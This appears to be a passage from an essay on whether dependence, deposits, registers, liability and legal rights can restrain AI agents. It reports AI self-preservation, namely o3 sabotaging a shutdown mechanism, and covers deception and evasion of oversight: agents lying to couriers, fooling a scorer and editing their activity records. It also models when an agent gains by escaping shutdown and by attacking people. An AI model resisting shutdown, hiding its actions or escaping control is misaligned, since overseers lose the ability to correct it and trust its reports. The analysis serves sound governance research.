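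Boudry and Friederich develop the first of these points in *The Selfish Machine?* by comparing AI systems to domesticated animals, whose breeders decide which ones reproduce. Many breeds of dog are meek and obedient because people kept aggressive dogs from breeding. Developers still choose which models to release and which to retire, so competition between models need not produce selfish ones. However, Boudry and Friederich warn that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people also breed fighting dogs. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision.

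Breeders also select only for traits they can see and care about. The furniture shop's agent pleased its owner while it lied to couriers. If operators keep the agents that make them money, they may breed agents that serve operators well and treat everyone else badly.

Hendrycks's argument also doesn't account for the fact that an evolved disposition can outlast the conditions that made it useful. Many people care about animals that can do nothing for them, probably because they evolved to care about each other. AI systems that learned to treat people well while they depended on people might likewise continue to do so afterwards. But that may not be enough to protect people, since human sympathy for animals has not ended battery farming.

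### How repairs could reward helpful AI

In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) supply the kind of model Cowen wanted. They begin with Butler's sentence about dependence and ask when natural selection would favour AI systems that benefit people, even if none of the systems wants to.

The population consists of AI copies, each using a fixed amount of computing power. Copies in a lineage share a policy, which passes to the next generation when developers train and deploy new models. A generation lasts between three months and a year. In each generation, a copy either helps people, for example by maintaining infrastructure, or acts selfishly. Helping uses a fraction c of the resources the copy could otherwise use to make more copies. A selfish copy uses all its resources to make copies.

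In normal times helping slows a lineage down. But the copies in a lineage also share weights, computers and power supplies, so they can all fail together. Lo and Zhao mention that in September 2026 OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. With probability p in each generation, a failure of this kind hits every copy, and the copies then have to be brought back. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s. The advantage of being helpful is the difference between them,

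r = s − (1 − s) = 2s − 1.

If people restore copies at random, s is 0.5 and r is 0. If they never make a mistake, both are 1. A lineage may also have some ability to restore itself, and h is that ability divided by people's ability to restore it.

Suppose for now that people reward AI systems only by restoring them. Lo and Zhao prove that selection then favours lineages in which the share of helpful behaviour is

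**p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)h/r.**

If this comes out below 0, the favoured share is 0, and if it comes out above 1, the favoured share is 1.

The first term is the value of helping as insurance against failure, which is greater when failures are common and helping takes few resources. The second is a deduction for selfish copies that people restore by mistake, since these benefit from the insurance without helping. The third is a deduction for self-repair, which makes the insurance less necessary.

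Suppose a shared failure has a 2% chance in each generation (p = 0.02), helping uses 5% of a copy's resources (c = 0.05), and people judge correctly 90% of the time (s = 0.9), which gives r = 0.8. The first term is then 0.4 and the second about 0.12, so a lineage that can't repair itself should help about 28% of the time. If it can restore itself a fifth as well as people can (h = 0.2), the third term is about 0.25 and the favoured share drops to 3%. Once h passes about 0.23, selection favours no help at all. The table shows how the favoured share changes with people's accuracy.

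| Self-repair compared with human repair, h | People always right, s = 1 | Right 90% of the time, s = 0.9 | Right 80% of the time, s = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

A comparison of three lineages shows why selection favours a mixture of selfish and helpful copies. None of the lineages can repair itself, and each runs for 50 generations, one of which brings a failure. In the first, every copy is selfish. It grows at full speed for 49 generations, but people restore only a tenth of it after the failure. In the second, every copy helps. It loses 5% of its growth in each normal generation, which compounds until it is only 8% as large as it would have been. People restore nine times as large a share of it as of the selfish lineage, but it still finishes 27% smaller. In the third, 28% of the copies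 help. It loses about half its size to slower growth, but people restore more than three times as large a share of it as of the selfish lineage, so it finishes about 1.6 times as large as the selfish lineage.

In the model, doing good for people in general gives a lineage no advantage over other lineages. Suppose one lineage maintains the power grid and people become richer as a result. They can then afford to repair AI systems faster, but if they repair all of them alike, the selfish lineages benefit just as much without helping to maintain the grid. With s at 0.5, selection does not favour helping, however much the AI systems depend on people. The same problem arises between a farmer and his hens. He needs them, but he gains little by treating them better than his competitors treat theirs unless the hens, or the people who buy the eggs, respond to how he in particular treats them.

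It may be hard to restore work to AI models based on what each one has earned. After its pauses in 2026, OpenAI resumed whole classes of work when it had better safeguards, rather than when particular models had earned it.

People can also reward helpful systems between failures, with money, data or computing power. Let B be the size of the reward, as a fraction of the resources a copy normally has for making new ones. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours complete helpfulness whenever rB is at least c, because a helpful copy then does at least as well in normal times and better after a failure. With the same numbers as before, a reward of 6.25% is enough, even if the lineage can repair itself perfectly. This supports Cowen's view that people can shape AI by choosing what to pay for. The reward works only if people control something that AI systems seek and can tell which systems are helpful.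 If they judge correctly only 60% of the time, the reward has to be 25%.

### How the incentive can disappear

Lo and Zhao then consider whether these conditions would last. A lineage could spend some of its resources on repairing itself. In the worked example, each 1% of its resources spent on helping brings extra restoration worth 16% of what people can provide. If spending the same 1% on its own repair systems brings more than that, selection favours a lineage that stops helping altogether. The change is sudden because helping and self-repair are two ways to get the same protection, and selection favours whichever provides more of it for the same resources.

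Dependence can also weaken without any improvement in the machines. If people can repair only a fixed number of copies, each copy receives less repair as the AI population grows. When h is 0.1, for example, the favoured share is about 16%. If the number of copies doubles while people's total repair capacity stays the same, h rises to 0.2 and the favoured share falls to 3%.

People may also stop judging accurately, because checking how an AI system has behaved takes time and money. A hospital that carefully investigates its scheduling agent helps every other hospital that uses the same model, though the others pay nothing. The customer who drops a dishonest roofer faces the same problem, since other customers benefit without sharing the burden.

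Lo and Zhao model this by dividing people into two inherited types, those who judge carefully and those who restore AI systems at random. When everyone shares the benefits equally, careful people bear the burden of judging alone and gradually die out. They can survive by keeping some of the benefits for themselves, but only once there are enough of them to affect what AI systems do. With the numbers above and no self-repair, at least 69% of people would have to judge with 90% accuracy before selection favoured any helpfulness.

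This is hard to believe as a claim about biology, because auditing software probably doesn't lead people to have fewer children. But the free-rider problem is real, and among firms it could take effect within months. One familiar solution is for a government or an industry body to make all the hospitals share the cost of checking, much as towns share the cost of inspecting restaurants.

Harsher penalties for selfish AI systems can backfire, even though punishing those systems seems easier than rewarding helpful ones. In an example from Lo and Zhao, helping reduces a copy's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and escaping from human control reduces it by 20%. People misjudge one copy in ten, and reduce the growth of every copy they judge selfish. If the penalty is below about 12%, openly selfish copies grow fastest. Between 12% and 56%, helpful copies do. Above 56%, mistaken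 penalties slow helpful copies so much that copies that pretend to help grow faster. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no lineage or growth at stake, but they also tried to fool a scorer to avoid bad marks.

A population of AI systems that people have trained or bred to be helpful can also lose the trait once people stop controlling which systems multiply. If people then restore systems at random, and helping reduces the number of copies a system leaves by 5% per generation, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish systems falls to about 8% of its starting value in 50 AI generations. If each AI generation lasts six months, that takes 25 years, or about one human generation.

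### When some help is too little

Even a lasting incentive to help may not produce enough help. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI affects how fast the human population grows. Helpful behaviour raises growth, selfish behaviour lowers it, and both effects become larger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If there is no limit to how large they can become, people eventually need the share of helpful behaviour to exceed

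harm ÷ (harm + benefit),

where harm is the damage from a given amount of selfish behaviour and benefit is the good done by the same amount of helpful behaviour.

If helping does as much good as selfishness does harm, more than half of what AI systems do must be helpful. If helping does twice as much good, more than a third must be. Selection favoured 28% in the example above, which would be too little in both cases. The AI systems would still help people to some extent while the human population declined towards zero. This outcome assumes that AI can keep growing quickly without human help.

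If AI cannot repair itself at all, however, Lo and Zhao prove that it cannot drive the human population to zero. As the human population falls, people can restore fewer AI systems after each failure, so the AI population also shrinks and does less harm. In one of their simulations, AI multiplies, people decline, AI collapses for lack of repairs, people recover, and the cycle repeats. At least in the model, complete dependence therefore protects the human species even when AI systems behave badly, but it does little to protect the people alive during a decline.

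Between these extremes, the outcome can depend on chance. When AI can partly repair itself and people's capacity to restore it grows with their numbers, a larger human population makes helpfulness more valuable to AI, which leads to further population growth. But AI also becomes more abundant, and so more harmful if it does not help enough. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point with different sequences of failures. In 52% of them, AI systems became helpful enough within ten human generations. In one of these successful runs, five failures in the first human generation limited AI's growth while the human population grew. Another run had only one early failure, and AI grew faster while people declined towards extinction.

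### What the model can and cannot support

These results come from a mathematical model, and Lo and Zhao call its thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody knows how often a whole lineage will fail at once, because there is no record of failures of the kind the model describes. At a failure rate of 2% per generation, a lineage would need rescuing once every 12 to 50 years, depending on how long a generation lasts. Developers also keep backups, and they usually want to repair a failed model because customers are paying for it, whether or not it has treated anyone else well.

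Lo and Zhao tested how much the result depends on the numbers by drawing 400,000 combinations at random from ranges they chose for illustration. With no self-repair and no rewards between failures, selection favoured enough help for human survival in only 2.4% of them. A reward of 20% raised this to 36%. It rose to 99.7% when they made failures more frequent, judgement more accurate, help less burdensome and the required share lower, all at once. They warn against reading these figures as probabilities, because the ranges were guesses and different guesses could make the future look either safe or hopeless.

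The assumption that copies act independently also matters. A lineage can partly insure itself only if some of its copies help while others do not. If all the copies act alike in each generation, selection favours either complete help or none. In the worked example it would favour none, since the lineage in which every copy helped finished behind the selfish one. Copies of a model have the same training and often make the same choice in the same situation. But thousands of copies working for different customers face different situations, so their behaviour probably falls somewhere between independence and complete agreement.

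The most serious difficulty may be that selection works too slowly. Lo and Zhao mostly assume that AI behaviour adjusts at once to whatever selection favours. When they simulated the adjustment for three sets of numbers, it typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations of AI, or 12 to 45 human generations. Developers redesign their models every few months, so a policy is unlikely to survive unchanged long enough for a small advantage to matter. In the near future, Boudry and Friederich's breeders probably have more influence than blind selection.

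Lo and Zhao's model also treats behaviour as inherited and leaves out strategic reasoning. A capable AI system might work out what people reward and adjust its behaviour within minutes. Dependence could then work faster than the model implies, because behaviour could improve before selfish systems failed and were eliminated. The same ability could also make deception more common.

The argument about whom people reward still holds despite these doubts, because it does not depend on particular values of p or c. If AI systems gain as much from people by treating them badly as by treating them well, their dependence gives them no reason to treat people well.

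### Would trade keep people needed?

Another argument is that people will always have something to offer, however capable AI becomes, because they don't need to be better than AI at anything to trade with it. Economists call this principle *comparative advantage*. It is based on what each party gives up by doing a task, known as the task's opportunity cost.

Suppose an AI system can draft 100 contracts or settle 10 customer disputes in an hour, while a person can draft one contract or settle one dispute. The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten contracts for each dispute it settles, while the person gives up only one. Both gain if the person settles disputes and the AI drafts between one and ten contracts in return for each. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* applies the same reasoning to a radiologist. An AI could diagnose thousands of other scans with the computing power it would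 need for one difficult case that requires a lot of context, so it makes sense to leave that case to the human.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people will have no work once machines can do everything better, but it leaves open how much the work will pay. If an hour of computing costs £1 and the AI can settle a dispute for 10p, nobody will pay a person more than 10p to spend an hour settling one. If the price of computing falls to 10p an hour, the person's hour is worth a penny. Econlib cites a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) in which wages likewise converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a person's skills.

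The ceiling would be much higher if computing power stayed scarce. If an hour of it could earn £1,000 elsewhere, settling a dispute by machine would cost £100, and a person could earn a good living settling disputes. Much therefore depends on how quickly firms can build more computers. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues that land and energy will eventually become the main constraints, because investment cannot produce more of them. Its author guesses that wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below what a person needs to live on within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within 100. These are one person's guesses about wages, and people could still live well on other income. They also concern a technology that can replace workers in every task, and Epoch AI grants that wages rose through two centuries of less complete automation.

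*AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that people are unlikely to be replaced as horses were, because they differ enough from AI to specialise and trade with it, and because they will own the AI systems and spend some of the profits on things that other people make. When a reader objected that comparative advantage guaranteed him work but not enough pay to eat, the author agreed, and called the argument plausible and supported by history but not a mathematical deduction. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* accepts that people may keep jobs in sport, entertainment and companionship, where customers want a human. But people still keep horses for entertainment too, and there are far fewer horses than before the car. No law of economics ensures that there will be as many jobs as people who want them.

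Whatever happens to wages, trade that benefits both sides may not restrain the AI, because the AI may lose almost nothing if the trade ends. In the example, the AI gains at most nine contracts from each hour of a person's work, or 9% of what it can produce in an hour. If the AI became ten times faster at both tasks, its comparative advantage would be the same, since it would still give up ten contracts to handle one dispute, but nine contracts would be less than 1% of its hourly output. In the repeated game, its outside option would then be very close to what it gets from cooperating. The person would still need the trade as much as before, so in Emerson's terms the AI would have gained power over him, even though what they trade hadn't changed.

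Inconvenience can also easily wipe out a small gain. If explaining a dispute to a person and checking his work takes 11p worth of computing, the AI will settle the dispute itself for 10p. Similarly, an employer can put up with a slow assistant who saves her an hour of work, but not if she has to spend two hours supervising him.

Finally, comparative advantage compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the possibility that one party takes what the other has. A farmer may be able to sell his labour to an AI company for 80p a day, while the land he lives on could hold solar panels worth £5 a day to it. A company that cared only about profit would rather have the land than his labour. If he owns the land and a court will defend his title, the company has to rent it from him, and he may live comfortably on the rent. His security then comes from the court and whoever enforces its judgments,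 because the company's need for his work is too small to stop it from taking his land.

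## Can dependence be built into AI agents on purpose?

A tenant who is about to emigrate has little reason to clean his flat, because he will never need this landlord again. A landlord who foresees this takes a month's rent as a deposit, so the tenant cleans the flat to get his money back. The deposit gives the tenant a need he would not otherwise have.

Several proposals would do something similar for AI agents, but none alone meets all four conditions for restraint. A register of agents, for instance, would help people notice defection, but it wouldn't make an agent depend on the people who noticed.

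### Names that last

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways to make agents recognisable. *Identity binding* links an agent's actions to a person or firm, as a number plate links a car to its keeper. With *certification*, somebody vouches for a property of the agent, such as that a human regularly reviews what it does. An *agent ID* identifies one running copy of an agent and can include the other two kinds of information. If the furniture shop's agent had such an ID, a courier who received a false label could warn other couriers about that particular agent.

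IDs of this kind help people notice bad behavior. If the register also links an agent's name to its owner, giving the agent a new name gains her little, because complaints about the old one follow her. A fresh start would then mean giving up her own good name rather than spending a few cents, but the owner bears that loss, not the agent.

Agents need credentials partly because nobody can recognise them by their habits. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of technical standards, points out that an agent may act differently each time it is given the same prompt. An operator could also earn a good reputation with an honest program and then substitute a dishonest one. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) presents a working prototype that verifies who operates an agent and that its code has not changed.

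Registers endanger privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that leaks could expose users, that less anonymity could discourage whistleblowers, and that criminals could steal IDs or use them to find agents worth attacking. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a registrar that would keep owners' identities confidential but let a counterparty check that an identifiable person stood behind an agent. Certificates can mislead people. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that websites with a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe were less trustworthy than those without one, perhaps because dishonest sites had more to gain from a seal.

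It is also unclear how long a bad record should last. Hadfield and Koh, in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), ask whether an agent that broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. Long records help people punish cheats, but they may also draw all the business to a few agents with long, good records. Hadfield and Koh also mention a more troubling theoretical result. If players can manipulate their records, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived players, although it sometimes survives among players who stay for a moderate time. An agent in AISI's tests edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so a register would have to keep its records where agents could not alter them.

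### Something to forfeit

A deposit works even on an agent with no future dealings to lose, whose δ is zero. Suppose an agent could cheat a customer out of £500, and customers catch a quarter of such frauds. If the agent forfeits a £2,000 deposit when caught, its expected loss is also £500, so on average it gains nothing from a single fraud.

But if the agent cheats 20 customers in one afternoon, before any of them complains, it takes £10,000. At least one customer will almost certainly catch it, but it forfeits only the £2,000 deposit. To prevent this, the deposit has to grow with the number of deals the agent has open, which can become expensive. An operator with 300 agents and a £2,000 deposit for each ties up £600,000, which at 8% interest would cost her £48,000 a year, even if every agent behaved perfectly.

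Misconduct is also hard to judge automatically. A program can check whether a file arrived on time, but not whether a box marked as hospital equipment contains a wardrobe.

Insurance ties up less money. Xu suggests compulsory insurance with premiums that depend on an agent's record and safety certificates. The insurer would pay the victim and then try to recover the money from the agent's sponsor, its auditors or its deposit. Insurance weakens restraint if premiums don't depend on conduct, because the insurer bears the loss. If premiums do depend on conduct, the insurer has a reason to inspect agents closely, which few couriers would do.

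Xu's plan to let agents borrow against a good record is less convincing, because a lender can't use a defaulter's damaged reputation to recover the loan, as it could by selling his van.

Freezing an agent's money would let a court act before the agent spent it. But Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level, so a court would have to rely on an exchange, a host or another firm that handles the agent's payments. An agent that avoided such firms could keep its money, though it would have fewer places to spend it.

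### A company run by software

A court can seize an agent's money more easily if the law treats the money as the agent's own. Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal personality for this purpose, without anything like human rights. A victim could then sue the agent, and a court could fine it or order it to stop. The law could also require it to carry insurance or post a bond.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, develop a version called an *A-corp*, short for algorithmic corporation. Humans would own it and have to disclose their ownership, while AI systems would run it. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Every official act would require a digital certificate, and the law would treat anything an AI did with that certificate as the company's own act, so the company could not excuse itself by blaming a copy of the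 AI that no longer exists.

The A-corp is meant to avoid having to decide which copy of an AI to punish. Arbel and colleagues argue that agents need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal. An AI that controls a company's certificate will therefore share it only with systems it trusts to spend the company's resources on the same goals. Companies whose managers share control with the wrong systems will run out of money and close. The surviving companies should each respond to fines as a single agent would, even if nobody knows how many copies each one runs.

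The argument holds only if the AI recognises that it can do less without money and has a use for the money later. The AI does not have to fear fines. An agent that only wants to make as much as possible by Friday has no reason to protect the company's funds after that.

A company can also protect the people behind it from liability. Suppose a scheme would earn its owner £5,000 but has a one-in-five chance of causing £100,000 of harm. If she runs it through a company with £1,000 in its account, and takes her profit out early, her expected loss is £200. If she were fully liable, it would be £20,000, and she would presumably drop the scheme. Qu and colleagues therefore want the people who enable or benefit from an agent to remain liable, especially if they left out required safeguards.

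Arbel and colleagues would nevertheless give owners limited liability by default, partly to encourage them to register. They point out that courts can already pursue an owner who gives a company too little money or uses it to hide fraud. They are willing to make owners fully liable if this is not enough.

The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued in 2018 for banning businesses run by algorithms, because he expected them to be useful mainly for crime and to move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could deny unregistered agents access to computing power and to large markets such as the United States. This would supply the fourth condition, because an agent could not easily do without its registered identity. But it would work only if sellers had to check an agent's registration, because some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with,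 and a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car could not have checked its certificate beforehand.

### Money and access that run out

An operator can give an agent less in the first place, rather than rely on taking something back through deposits or fines. Arbel and colleagues describe digital permissions that would, for example, let an agent spend up to $100 or act only until a certain date. When the permission expires, the agent has to get another.

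Paying an agent's running costs in small instalments preserves its need for its supplier. If an operator pays a year in advance, then discovers a fraud and can't recover the money, the agent can carry on without her for the rest of the year. With a discount factor (δ) of 0.9 a week, a loss that begins a year from now counts only about 0.4% as much as the same loss beginning today. If she pays weekly, the loss begins within days.

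Short grants also limit the harm an agent can do before anybody notices, whether or not it cares about renewal. But the need for renewal restrains the agent only if someone reviews its conduct first. Spending ten minutes a week reviewing each of 300 agents would take 50 hours, more than a full-time job. If the operator saves that time by automating renewals, the agent loses nothing by cheating.

Interruptions can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. If an agent's access expires on a Friday afternoon while it is paying wages, the employees have to wait until Monday for their pay. And the hold over the agent disappears once it earns enough to cover its own running costs, as Automaton's agents are supposed to do.

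### Contracts with powerful AI

The proposals so far suit agents that a court or an operator could control. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider future systems with human-level ability and goals that people do not share. They argue that people and such systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side did, each would do best to permanently disable or destroy it, although both would lose a great deal in the conflict.

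Salib and Goldstein think that a promise not to harm AI systems needlessly, like the legal protection some animals have, would do little to resolve the dilemma. *Beyond Control*, a summary of their argument on the forum LessWrong, explains that people could abandon a burdensome promise whenever attacking looked safer, so a small change in the balance of power might end the peace.

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for certain wrongs. In a commentary for LawAI, they note that the law already gives corporations and states such rights. An AI that could sell its work and keep the proceeds would gain from every exchange, and so would its customers. In the 2024 version of the article, they compare this to trade encouraging peace between countries, and argue that the gains from trade would far exceed those from war. Many small exchanges matter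 more than one large bargain, for the same reason that repetition encourages cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

Contract rights meet the first condition by giving an AI a need for people, who can withhold their trade. These rights do not prevent an AI from hiding what it does or from trading with other AI systems instead. AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), a podcast interview, discusses several objections, including doubts about comparative advantage. An AI's gain from trade may become negligible, as in the example of contracts and disputes, while its chance of winning a conflict grows.

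An example shows how these two changes interact. Suppose trade with people is worth 1 a year to an AI, and each year counts for 95% as much as the one before, so all its future trade is worth 20. A successful attack would bring it 200, and a failed one would leave it with nothing. The AI does better by trading unless an attack has more than a 10% chance of success.

Owning property can make an AI either less or more likely to attack. If the AI has saved 30, it would also lose those savings in a failed attack, so the chance of success it needs for an attack to be worthwhile rises to about 22%. But it can also spend its savings on computers and allies. If that raises its chance of success from 8% to 25%, an AI that would have kept the peace without savings now does better by attacking. Human property owners seldom face this choice, because no single owner can buy enough power to defeat all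 the others.

The comparison with countries is also only partly reassuring. Britain and Germany were major trading partners in 1914, and they went to war even though both expected to lose trade. Still, trade gives both sides some reason to keep the peace, which a bare promise does not. It also gives people something to lose if they attack first.

### In use, in trial or on paper

Most of these arrangements do not exist yet. Hadfield and Koh wrote in September 2025 that agents had no system of legal identity and registration. In March 2026, Arbel and colleagues described a registry that no one had built yet.

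| Arrangement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Limited, expiring permissions for software | In everyday use, including for some agents |
| Registers on blockchains, such as ERC-8004 | In use, but voluntary |
| Verified link between an operator and an agent's code | Prototype, in *Binding Agent ID* |
| Confidential legal registrar for agents | Proposal, in *Law at the Speed of AI* |
| Compulsory insurance or deposits for agents | Proposals by Xu and by Qu and colleagues |
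| Companies run by AI, with a public registry | Proposal by Arbel and colleagues |
| Contract and property rights for AI systems | Proposal by Salib and Goldstein |

Wyoming and Tennessee already have laws that recognise organisations governed partly by software, which Arbel and colleagues see as a precedent for A-corps. But the laws do not make an AI program a legal person, and Qu and colleagues observe that legal systems still look to developers and operators when AI causes harm.

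### When a need becomes a motive

All the proposals that give an agent something to lose face the same objection. A man about to lose his house has a strong reason to work hard, but also to steal from his employer. An agent that needs money or computing power may likewise try to get it by fraud or escape, whereas one that only wants to make today's deliveries has no reason to.

Some evidence supports this worry. Arbel and colleagues describe 2025 experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. When prompts added that the computer held the model's only copy and that the model would never run again after a shutdown, models that had already resisted shutdown did so more often, although the effect was fairly small. The experiments did not give the models money or property, but they suggest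 that raising the apparent stakes can make some models harder to stop.

Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers usually regard an AI's pursuit of resources as a danger, but they answer that whoever controls the resources gains leverage over the AI. If a system secretly copies its weights to another computer, the copy still needs computing power, and firms that can deal with a registered company will hesitate to sell to an anonymous program. This is a good answer unless the copy can steal computing power.

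Both sides can be right, depending on the circumstances. Let N be how much an agent values keeping something it needs. Let h be its chance of keeping it by behaving well, and s its chance of keeping it by theft or escape. Let c be what the attempt would cost it in other ways, such as neglected work or offended scruples. The agent does better to try theft or escape if

**N(s − h) > c.**

A greater need makes the agent more reluctant to misbehave when good behaviour is a more reliable way than theft to keep what it needs (h is larger than s), and more tempted to steal when theft is more reliable.

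Suppose N is 10 and c is 2. An agent whose operator renews its access 95% of the time when it behaves well has no reason to attempt an escape that works 60% of the time. If the operator then announces that she will shut it down on Friday whatever it does, its chance of continuing by behaving well drops to zero, and even an escape with a 30% chance of success is worth trying. If the agent had valued its continuation at 5 instead of 10, it would have accepted the shutdown.

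The danger is therefore greatest when people create a strong need in an agent and then stop rewarding good conduct. OpenAI's pauses stopped agents whether or not they had behaved well, which might be risky with agents that strongly wanted to keep running. The danger also grows with ability, because a more capable agent has a better chance of escaping. Creating needs could help restrain an agent that people can easily catch, but could make one that they can't catch more dangerous.

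An agent without lasting wants is not necessarily safe either, as the break-in at Hugging Face suggests. But once it finishes its task or runs out of time, it no longer has a reason to resist the people who stop it.

### Punishing the operator instead

People could avoid creating these motives by sanctioning someone who already has plenty to lose. If the furniture shop's owner posts the deposit and pays the fines, her agent doesn't have to want money. Xu objects that operators who bear full liability will keep agents under tight control and so limit what the agents can do, but that control is an advantage for anyone worried about misconduct.

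Arbel and colleagues doubt that this is enough. They compare it to a law that could punish only Wal-Mart when a Wal-Mart employee went on a murderous rampage. The company might have had no warning, while the employee knew his own plans and could have stopped himself. The comparison is weaker for AI, because whoever controls a model can retrain every copy and examine its recorded reasoning, which no employer can do with an employee. But an operator who rents a closed model from somebody else may not be able to do this, and then it is better to hold the developer liable. Qu and colleagues report that in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability case to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide.

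Liability is also limited because, as Hadfield and Koh point out, few legal systems hold people responsible for harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. They add that instructions to agents are becoming as general as "go make $1 million". An operator who gives that instruction can foresee that something may go wrong, but perhaps not that her agent will invoice strangers. A law could make her liable anyway, which would give her a reason to narrow her instructions.

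Even under strict liability, an operator can't pay more than she has. If she owns £20,000 and her agent could do £1 million worth of damage, most of the possible loss falls on other people. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer could refuse to cover the agent or insist on safeguards before the agent started work.

Sanctions on the operator fail more completely if she is abroad, anonymous, dead or indifferent to what happens to her. An agent that pays its own bills could outlast her. While she is still around, people can set the agent's accounts and permissions to expire unless a named person accepts responsibility and renews them. This works whether or not the agent wants a renewal, because it stops without one. But the agent can keep running after its other accounts expire if it has found a host that accepts its money without asking for a name.
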